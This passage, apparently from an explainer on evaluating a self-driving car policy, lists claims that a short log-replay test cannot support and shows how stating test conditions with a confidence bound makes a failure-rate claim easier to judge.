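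| The policy will stop for a pedestrian who steps out | No, because the test contains no such pedestrian |
| Other drivers will have time to react while the car recovers | No, because log replay can't show it and reactive traffic assumes how people respond |
| The car will cause fewer deaths than human drivers | No, because the test is far too short and covers only one kind of danger |

A claim is easier to judge if it includes the test conditions. For example, a developer could write that the policy failed to recover in 3 of 300 scenes, drawn at random from daytime motorway logs, with shifts of up to 1 metre, rendered images and reactive traffic. This puts its failure rate under those conditions below about 2.6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. "The policy recovers 99 per cent of the time" describes the same result, but a reader could think it applies to driving in general.
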